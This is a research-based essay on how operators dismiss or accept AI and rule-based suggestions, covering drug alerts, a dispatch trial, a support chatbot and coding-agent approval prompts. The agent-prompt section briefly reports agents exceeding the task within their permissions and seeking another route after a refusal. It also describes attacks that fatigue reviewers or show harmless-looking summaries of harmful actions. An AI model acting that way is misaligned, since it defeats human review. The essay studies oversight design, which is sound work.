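| 1 second (one click) | 3.3 seconds | 14% |
| About 5.7 seconds | 0 | 30% |
| 10 seconds (a compulsory reason) | −3 seconds | 40% |

Over 100 suggestions, the same model with the same accuracy therefore saves operators five and a half minutes if they can dismiss a suggestion with one click, but loses them five minutes if they must give a reason for each dismissal.

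Operators may dismiss good suggestions too when dismissal is easy. But in this example, with one-click dismissal, the operator would have to dismiss just over half of the useful suggestions before the average gain disappeared.

The sum is valid only if nobody accepts a bad suggestion. Requiring a reason for dismissal makes this less likely, because an operator can save nine seconds by accepting with one click. The sum also counts only time. If a suggestion occasionally prevents a death, an organisation may reasonably accept a loss of seconds on all the others. This is the argument for hard stops, which block the operator's work until she responds.

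### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors have dismissed advice from prescribing software for decades, mostly warnings based on fixed rules about doses, allergies and drug combinations. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* later found that doctors at one hospital still overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions.

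Many of these overrides were sound. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, clinicians or pharmacists checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records. The results across the review depended heavily on the type of alert.

| Subject of the alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
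|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Drug interactions | 0% to 95% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide that a hospital can't use the published average to judge its own overrides. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding a warning was "will monitor". A doctor who prescribes the drug anyway but orders extra blood tests has used the warning, even though her response is logged as an override.

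*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary-care practices that had already filtered out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The inappropriate overrides were often serious, exposing patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

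A high share of appropriate responses can be misleading, as the data in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) show, though the paper doesn't quite draw that conclusion. The researchers reviewed 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul and judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and doctors responded inappropriately to 15 of those. A doctor who overrode every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so these figures don't describe the whole hospital, and the reviewers agreed only modestly with one another.

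### Quieter alerts and fewer alerts

The Seoul hospital had tried to make its alerts easy to ignore. Its software shows a coloured message under the prescription while the doctor is typing, without using a pop-up or requiring a response. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 2.7 million of these messages over 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, which the researchers considered low. The rate began to climb after about a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

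It's doubtful that the quieter design caused the low rate. Cha and colleagues had no comparison group with pop-ups, and they counted an alert as heeded if the logs showed that the doctor changed or deleted the order. Park and colleagues later found that doctors often entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. Their totals imply that doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as heeded in their sample. The quieter design surely saves doctors some interruptions, but neither study shows that it made them heed more of the important warnings.

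Removing poor alerts may help more than redesigning the button that closes them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Clinicians also did not steadily lose interest in six newly introduced reminders, as they would have if people simply tire of an alert with time. These are only associations, and clinicians who received many reminders may also have had more complicated patients.

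### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which Copenhagen's emergency service tested an AI alert that dispatchers could ignore. A model analyzed emergency calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded it. The alert was conspicuous but didn't interrupt the dispatcher's other work. Dispatchers who heeded it had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

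The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest and a national register later confirmed it.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for CPR | 64.8% | 61.9% |

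None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points in recognition, which was hardly possible when dispatchers without the alert already recognised nine arrests in ten. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to +7 points, so the alert may have helped a little. More discouragingly, the alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, yet those who saw it were no faster than those who didn't.

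Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on the screen. This is partly understandable, because about 82% of the alerts in that group were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert across all the calls the model processed, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A city might well accept that trade-off, but it would first need to know how many other patients would wait longer as a result.

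Dispatchers who ignored an alert were usually right but occasionally made a disastrous mistake. Blomberg and colleagues recommend fewer false alerts and more training. The dispatchers also had little to help them tell true alerts from false ones, since, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool didn't explain its predictions. They could notice the output but had no quick way to judge it, which is the difficulty Glassman and colleagues describe. An alert that quoted the caller's words, such as "he's making a snoring noise", might have let them check it by asking about the man's breathing, though the trial didn't test this.

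### Support agents who ignored most of the replies

A customer-support tool did much better, although its users ignored most of what it offered. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The tool used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to suggest replies and link to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

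Agents with access to the tool solved 15% more problems per hour. On average they followed only 38% of its suggestions, and the middle half of agents followed between 23% and 50%. The fifth of agents who followed it least in their first month still became about 10% more productive, while the fifth who followed it most gained close to 25%.

Part of that difference may come from the agents, because those who had most to gain may also have been the most willing to follow the tool. The measure of adoption also misses some influence, because it counted a suggestion as adopted only if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. An agent who took the idea but worded it differently was counted as having ignored it. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When it broke down, those who had followed it closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it.

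Agents could ignore a suggested reply by typing their own, but typing took longer than accepting, and the freedom to ignore advice protects quality only if people are willing to do the extra work. This may explain why the most skilled agents adopted more suggestions over time, even though they became no more productive and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of these agents accepted adequate replies to save effort.

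The tool also made no suggestions when it had too little training data on a topic. On a normal day, 30% to 40% of chats had no suggestions.

### What a high dismissal rate means

Managers may take a high dismissal rate as proof that the advice is bad, and sometimes they are right. In the Seoul sample, doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and 93% of the alerts were irrelevant.

A tool can be worthwhile even if people ignore most of its suggestions. Agents passed over 62% of the support tool's suggestions, and the company still gained a great deal. The worked example shows how quick dismissal makes this possible, since a suggestion that is useful only 15% of the time still saves time overall if dismissing it takes one second. In Copenhagen, fewer than one alert in five was correct, but a correct one could help save a life. A lower rate of false alerts would therefore be an improvement only if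 the model didn't start missing more cardiac arrests.

Good advice can have a high dismissal rate for reasons that have little to do with its quality. It may arrive among too many other messages or tell operators about something they have already dealt with. Operators may also be wrong to dismiss it, as the reviewers in primary care concluded about almost a third of the overrides they checked.

A very high dismissal rate can show that alerts are not useful. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted almost none of the drug alerts. Unless clinicians were acting on alerts they had overridden, the alerts took up time and changed nothing, so the organisation should fix or remove them whether or not they were correct.

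One useful figure is under-reliance, the share of correct suggestions that operators reject. Doctors in the Seoul sample mishandled 15 of 28 relevant alerts, or 54%. Copenhagen's dispatchers failed to recognise 22 of 318 cardiac arrests that the model had correctly flagged, or 7%. The two systems had similarly high rates of false alerts, but the Copenhagen dispatchers could also hear the caller and usually recognised the arrest for themselves. To measure under-reliance, reviewers have to examine a sample of dismissed suggestions and sort them by type, since an overall figure can hide several good categories behind one bad one.

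### After a dismissal

If the dispatcher closes "Send police" and the same message returns a minute later, she has to dismiss it again and has learned nothing. Repeats are common. In the records that Ancker and colleagues examined, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts had already appeared for the same patient that year. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had taken the drug before. Overriding such an alert is often sensible, because years of tolerating a combination are some evidence that it is safe for that patient.

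Repeated alerts can also lead people to miss a new danger. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to one group of antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts while treating him with other drugs. When a new allergy alert appeared, they missed it and continued a drug he should not have had. His condition worsened and he later died.

A dismissed suggestion should return only if something relevant has changed, and it should state the change first. If the caller now says that the man has a knife, the panel can show "Caller reports a knife. Consider police." It shouldn't repeat the suggestion because of a second transcript of the same shouting. A snoozed suggestion can return without any change, because the operator asked for the reminder. A colleague who takes over the call should also be able to see the suggestion and what the first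 dispatcher did with it, since the colleague hasn't dismissed anything.

The record of a dismissal should go to whoever takes over the case and to the people who review the system. It should include what was on the screen at the time, since a dismissal that looks reckless afterwards may have been reasonable given what the operator could see. Reviewers should sample accepted suggestions as well as dismissed ones, because checking only dismissals would add to the personal penalty for disagreeing that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled.

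Asking for a reason each time an operator dismisses a suggestion adds less to the record than it seems to. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification for overriding critical alerts. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no recorded reason for 37.7% of overrides, even though doctors could pick one from a menu. An optional box, or a short conversation about a few cases each week, would probably produce fewer but more honest reasons.

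Whether the model should learn from dismissals is a harder question. LookOut learned by noting which messages led its user to open the calendar soon afterwards. That works for scheduling, because the user is the best judge of whether he wants his calendar. A dispatcher's click is much weaker evidence that a suggestion was unhelpful. She may have closed the panel because the suggestion was wrong, because she had already called the police, or because the panel covered the address. A model trained to avoid dismissals would learn to stop showing unwelcome warnings, including correct ones. If the Copenhagen model had learned this way, the 22 missed arrests would have trained it not to issue alerts on similar calls.

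Dismissals are better evidence about the timing and number of messages than about whether the advice was right, and developers can reasonably use them to delay a message or combine two into one. To learn whether the advice was right, the model needs data on what the crew found when they arrived. Even then, heavy use of the advice can make the data less useful. The support tool learned from the best agents' chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that as those agents adopt more of its replies, they give it fewer new solutions to learn from.

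Operators should also know what their clicks do. Amershi and colleagues recommend showing people how their actions will change the system's later behaviour, as when a social network tells users that hiding an advert will affect which ones they see. A dispatcher who closes a panel to clear her screen should know whether she has removed one message or changed what her colleagues will see tomorrow. Amershi and colleagues also recommend global controls, so on a shared console someone has to decide who may switch off a type of suggestion. One dispatcher could reasonably silence minor prompts for herself during a difficult call, but the people responsible for the service should decide whether to turn off cardiac arrest alerts for a whole centre, after checking how many arrests dispatchers would miss without the alerts.

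## When to slow the operator down

Quick dismissal works well when the operator can see at a glance whether a suggestion is good. If she can't, a designer may add friction, meaning a deliberate extra step or delay before she can accept or dismiss it.

Friction on acceptance guards against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Friction on acceptance would have been a step that made pilots look at that engine's gauges before shutting it down.

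An extra step before dismissal guards against neglect, such as a doctor closing an allergy alert without reading it. Some prescribing software requires the doctor to give a reason before closing the alert.

People easily confuse adding a step before an operator accepts a suggestion with adding one before the operator dismisses it. Both look like caution, but they have opposite effects. Requiring a reason to close the suggestion "Send police", for example, discourages disagreement and so makes automation bias more likely. Before adding a step, a designer therefore has to know whether operators are wrongly accepting suggestions or wrongly dismissing them.

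| Form of friction | On the dispatch console | Side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The dispatcher picks a service, then sees "Send police" and may change her choice | Acceptance | She has to make a full decision before getting any help |
| Forced wait | "Send police" appears after 30 seconds | Acceptance | The wait uses up most of a forty-second decision |
| Advice on request | The panel stays blank until she clicks "Show suggestion" | Acceptance | She may not think to ask for the warning she needs |
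| Typed reason | She has to explain her choice before the console accepts it | Whichever button requires it | It takes her attention off the caller, and reasons typed in a hurry are often poor |
| Hard stop | The console blocks her choice | Usually dismissal | It also blocks justified exceptions |

### Making people think before they accept

Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice are examples of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make the person reason about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs,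 the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The three forms of friction did not differ significantly from one another. Together they more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did far better on those meals, and friction recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

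Overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the averages roughly imply that friction lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. The drop may be due to chance, but we would expect one if friction also leads people to reject some good advice.

Participants rated the designs with friction as more complex than those without (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. But average ratings for liking and trust did not differ significantly between the designs with and without friction. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate friction better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that make them think harder.

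Buçinca and colleagues also report that friction helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than others. This was true for the full answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But on the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%).

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, a milder form of friction in which people have to work out the missing parts themselves. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in a second, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that full explanations reduce it more.

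In *AI Watchdog*, a warning during the conversation made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot, but a version that also required a typed reply had no detectable benefit over no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. One possible explanation is that typing the reply took attention away from the chatbot's message, though the researchers didn't measure attention. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI. Handling such emergencies is much closer to a dispatch centre's work than choosing ingredients is.

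### A drug alert that was hard to override

The clearest evidence on dismissal comes from a trial at the health system Penn Medicine, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine quotes Strom as calling this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions shown to matter. Its doctors already had an alert for the combination, but alert fatigue made them likely to ignore it.

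The researchers built a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist stepped in.

| | Nearly hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

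The university's review board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had received urgently needed drugs late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that denying it to the other patients would be unethical.

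If the hard-stop group had responded like the other group, about 26 of its alerts would have ended without a reorder. The alert therefore changed about 85 orders and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 orders changed. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, which the count of orders doesn't measure. The measure of success also obscured the harm, because it would have counted a doctor giving up on a drug the patient needed as a desired response.

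Most prescribing alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. It describes the nearly hard stop as an exception, along with an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose. Both alerts discouraged a treatment that some patients needed. At Penn, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs in Strom's study, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, which also slows the doctor down but lets the pharmacist recognise a justified exception.

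### How confirmation wears out

An approval prompt, such as a coding agent's request to delete a folder, slows the operator down before they accept an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

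Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, not much higher than the 3% rate at which Claude Code's users reject commands in general.

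Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer whose files are at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The decline may also partly reflect who was still working after 50 prompts. Even so, 86% is a very high failure rate for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

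People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). The rate depends on the task and the setting, but in neither experiment could an organisation have relied on the prompt as its only safeguard.

Software practitioners describe the same decline in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may show habit or fatigue, so a vendor shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user trusts the agent with that kind of action. Refusing can also create more work, because agents are built to respond by looking for another way to do the task, which may need its own prompt.

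When every action needs approval, some users turn off all prompts, including those for dangerous actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts because the alternative was to answer hundreds in a session.

Attackers can exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

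### Why plans draw more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of individual commands, probably for several reasons. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. A command often doesn't show what it will do. The filesystem analysis gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

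Plans also come up less often, so users have less chance to form a habit. And rejecting a plan gets the user a better one, while rejecting a command mostly delays the work.

A high rejection rate doesn't prove that people review plans well. Users may reject many sound plans because they want the work done differently. Anthropic doesn't report any test of whether users catch errors planted in plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. That can be a mistake, because an agent may do more than the task requires while staying within its permissions.

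In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants judged AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. After a first rating, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

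The group prompted to look for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that prompt. But the difference was significant only against the what-if group, not against the people who just clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. Doing both exercises didn't help either. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing between the two.

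Some agent platforms now let operators do more than approve or reject an action. The Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon Web Services system with a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a separate procedure for the operator to take back control, change the details or add information. It also reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Those users still oversee the agent, but they step in when something looks wrong instead of at every step.

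### The argument that deference undermines judgement

The case for friction has so far rested on errors, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to a machine can be wrong for other reasons. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which the operator follows an output without looking at available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which she sees the evidence and follows the output anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and concentrate on the strong form.

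The paper's main example is a radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule benign. He sees that the nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years, both established warning signs, so he concludes that it is probably not benign. But he believes the software has more authority than he does, so he discharges the patient. On a common philosophical account, people act autonomously only if the beliefs that guide them are not plainly inconsistent. The radiologist acts against his own conclusion, so he isn't acting fully autonomously.

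Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure and has good reason to think the software is more reliable, because deferring then follows from what he believes. They reply that if he keeps deferring while the software's errors accumulate, without trusting it less, he is no longer revising his beliefs as an autonomous person should.

The exception may be larger than they suggest. The less careful operator in the earlier example of 100 calls would have done better by always deferring to the panel. This changes when an operator has information the model lacks, for instance that the caller has just mentioned a medical bracelet.

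Their other argument concerns the people affected. Organisations keep a person in high-stakes decisions so that someone weighs the reasons for and against acting in each case. An operator who says "the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system, but hasn't justified what happened to this patient. They add that an error caused by such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with authority to act alone. That is hard to accept from the patient's side, since the harm is the same and the patient would presumably prefer whichever arrangement makes fewer errors. The argument is more convincing as a complaint against an organisation that promises human judgement but has operators simply approve the system's suggestions.

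They propose two remedies:

- **Reflection machines** ask the operator questions before she acts, such as why the system made this recommendation, what else could explain the case, and what it may have overlooked.
- **Defeaters** show her reasons to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater questions the data behind it ("Transcript missing for 12 seconds"). A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion ("Caller mentioned a medical bracelet").

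Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias. These also suit a dispatcher better than a reflection machine does, because she can read one line while the caller is talking. The researchers' case rests on argument, and they report no trial of either remedy. They concede that compulsory reflection can become routine, that too many defeaters can overload the operator, and that reflection needs at least some spare time. They also don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, so a centre that gives its dispatchers too many calls can't blame them for deferring to the AI.

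An alternative that adds no step to individual cases is to hold operators accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding by Skitka and her colleagues that people made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they were accountable in this way.

### When delay is the harm

In urgent work, deliberately slowing the operator down can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a dispatcher had forty seconds to choose, the thirty-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would leave only ten. It would delay the suggestion just as a slow model does, and every caller would wait longer, including those for whom the suggestion was right.

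Friction on acceptance is worthwhile only if:

*e* × *g* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *l* × *R* + *D*

Here *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *g* is the extra share of wrong suggestions that operators correct because of friction, and *W* is the harm each would have done. On the other side, *l* is the extra share of right suggestions that operators lose because of friction, *R* is the harm of losing one, and *D* is the average harm from delay.

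In the experiment with meals, *g* was about 0.19 and *l* about 0.05. If both kinds of error do equal harm and delay does none, friction reduces overall harm only when more than 21% of suggestions are wrong. If following a wrong suggestion does ten times as much harm as losing a right one, the threshold falls to 2.6%. A dispatch centre would need its own estimates of *g* and *l*, because these come from a task with no urgency and the estimate of *l* is uncertain. The formula still shows why friction becomes harder to justify as a model improves, unless the model's remaining errors are very harmful.

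A similar calculation applies to making alerts slower to dismiss. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers saw roughly 1,450 false alerts. A ten-second step to close each one would have added only about four hours over the whole trial, and would have given dispatchers a second chance at the 22 cardiac arrests they missed despite a correct alert. But the delays would have come during emergency calls, and after hundreds of false alerts many dispatchers would probably have clicked through the extra step as well.

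### Where friction belongs

Most suggestions should take one click to accept and one to dismiss, because people stop reading a prompt that they see all day. A few deserve more:

- **Friction on acceptance** belongs on actions that are hard to undo, provided that the operator has evidence to check them against and time to do it.
- **Friction on dismissal** belongs on warnings where a miss would be grave, provided that they are right often enough for people to keep reading them and that justified exceptions have a quick way through.

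| Output | To accept | To dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| "Send police" to the man at the bus stop | One click | One click |
| "Cancel the ambulance" | Read the caller's latest words, then confirm | One click |
| "Possible cardiac arrest" | One click | Ask whether the patient is breathing normally |
| An agent's command to run a routine test | No prompt | Stop it at any time |
| An agent's command to delete a live database | See what would be lost and whether a backup exists, then confirm | One click |
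| A warning about a dangerous drug combination | One click | A short call with a pharmacist, with an immediate route for emergencies |

The testers' falling catch rate supports keeping friction rare, and the drug trial supports letting operators get past it quickly. Reserving friction for actions that are hard to undo is a matter of judgement, since none of these experiments compared reversible actions with irreversible ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would help people see which prompts matter.

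An organisation should test each extra step on a sample of cases before making it permanent, counting the errors operators catch, the good advice they lose and the people who wait longer. Strom's team found the four delays because it was monitoring patients as well as orders.

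## What the console should do when the model misses its deadline

A suggestion helps only if it reaches the operator while she can still use it. The response deadline therefore depends on her task, and a centre should work it out before it looks at how fast the model runs:

response deadline = time at which the choice falls due − time she needs to weigh the advice

Suppose the dispatcher has 40 seconds to choose and the software sends the transcript to the model at second 30, leaving her 10 seconds to decide. If she needs 3 seconds to read "Send police" and compare it with what she has heard, the suggestion must be on her screen within 7 seconds. Network and display delays take up some of that time, so the model has a little less.

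Developers usually describe a model's speed with percentiles. A 95th percentile of 6 seconds means that 95% of replies take at most 6 seconds. If the 99th percentile is 12 seconds, then between 1% and 5% of calls will miss a 7-second deadline, which is 4 to 20 calls in a shift of 400.

An average response time can hide missed deadlines. *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (2026) describes an AI tool for planning school projects with a mean response time of 4.5 seconds, a median of 3.8 and a 90th percentile of 9.2. With those response times, the model in the dispatch console would meet its deadline on average but miss it on at least 40 of 400 calls.

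The time needed to weigh advice also depends on whether it matches the person's own choice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. The second choice took a baseline of about 4 seconds, but participants needed only 54% as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. If dispatchers behave similarly and the panel agrees with them half the time, an average of 3 seconds would mean about 2.1 seconds when it agrees and 3.9 when it disagrees. The suggestions that matter most, those that might change the dispatcher's mind, would then have to arrive within about 6 seconds, so a deadline based on the average would be too late for them.

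### Latency limits in existing products

Deadlines are tightest for typing suggestions, because a suggested ending is useless once the user has typed past it. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), which describes a feature that completes sentences in emails, set a target of under 60 milliseconds for 90th-percentile latency. *An Ensemble Approach to Personalized Real Time Predictive Writing for Experts* (2023) set a limit of 100 milliseconds for a similar tool. Its developers ruled out three language models as too slow and used GPT-2, whose 99th-percentile latency was 102 milliseconds, with a simpler statistical model that supplied about 31% of the suggestions.

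A clinician ordering a test can wait longer. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide covers software that shows clinicians, as they write an order, whether the patient's insurer will pay and whether it must approve the order first. The insurer's system must respond within 5 seconds 90% of the time; an earlier draft required 95%. The limit is 10 seconds for booking an appointment and for some orders where the insurer hasn't had a recent chance to fetch the patient's records.

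Some of the companies that have to build these systems objected. Three change requests either proposed allowing later answers or called the real-time requirement untenable. Many insurers' existing approval processes take several minutes or more. HL7 replied that clinicians and patients need the information when they make the decision, and that insurers would have to adapt their systems or build new ones. Like the dispatch deadline, this one is based on when people have to decide, and the system has to meet it. HL7 accepts that insurers will sometimes have to give a less complete answer as a result.

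One of the two main ways to meet a deadline that a model keeps missing is to start the work earlier. HL7 encourages insurers to collect a patient's details when a visit begins, so that most of the work is done before the clinician signs an order. A dispatch centre could send the transcript at second 20 instead of second 30, but the model would then miss whatever the caller said in those ten seconds.

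The other option is to use a faster model, even if it is less accurate. CoMAP's developers first tried several cooperating AI agents to improve its responses, but gave up that design because it often took more than 10 seconds. For example, a slow model might improve the dispatcher's choice on 10% of the calls it answers in time but meet the deadline on only 75% of calls, while a fast model might improve 8% and meet the deadline on 99%. Over 400 calls, the slow model would improve 30 choices and the fast one about 32, even though the slow model would score higher in a test that ignored the deadline.

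### When silence looks like an all-clear

A blank panel can mean either that the model timed out or that it found nothing. This ambiguity is most dangerous on a console that shows descriptive flags, where a missing flag normally means that the model found no risk.

If 20 of the 400 calls in each shift involve a real risk of violence and 3% of calls time out, then over a hundred shifts an average of 60 risky calls will look safe only because the model was late. The figure will be higher if risky calls time out more often than others, as they might if frightened callers produce long, confused transcripts.

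When the panel is blank, the call is much more likely to be risky if the model timed out than if it checked the call and found nothing. Suppose that 5% of all calls are risky, that the same share of timed-out calls are risky, and that the model flags 90% of risky calls when it answers in time and never raises a false alarm. Then about 0.5% of the calls it checks and leaves unflagged are risky. A dispatcher who mistakes a timeout for a clean result therefore underestimates the risk nearly tenfold.

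Medical software has the same problem. Some record systems hide the message that a treatment is covered and needs no approval, because that is the usual answer. If the insurer's server fails, clinicians also see no message and may wrongly assume they can go ahead. HL7 requires any system that hides this message to guard against that misunderstanding during an outage.

A silent failure of alarm software contributed to the blackout that hit parts of the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. The software, at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, stalled shortly after 14:14. The operators depended on alarms to notice changes in the grid, and for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped. Most of the instruments were still sending valid data, which the operators could have checked by hand if they had known. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a fault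 on a power line, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. The operators kept discounting other people's warnings on the basis of outdated information. The company's computer staff had received automatic messages that machines were failing, but they didn't tell the operators.

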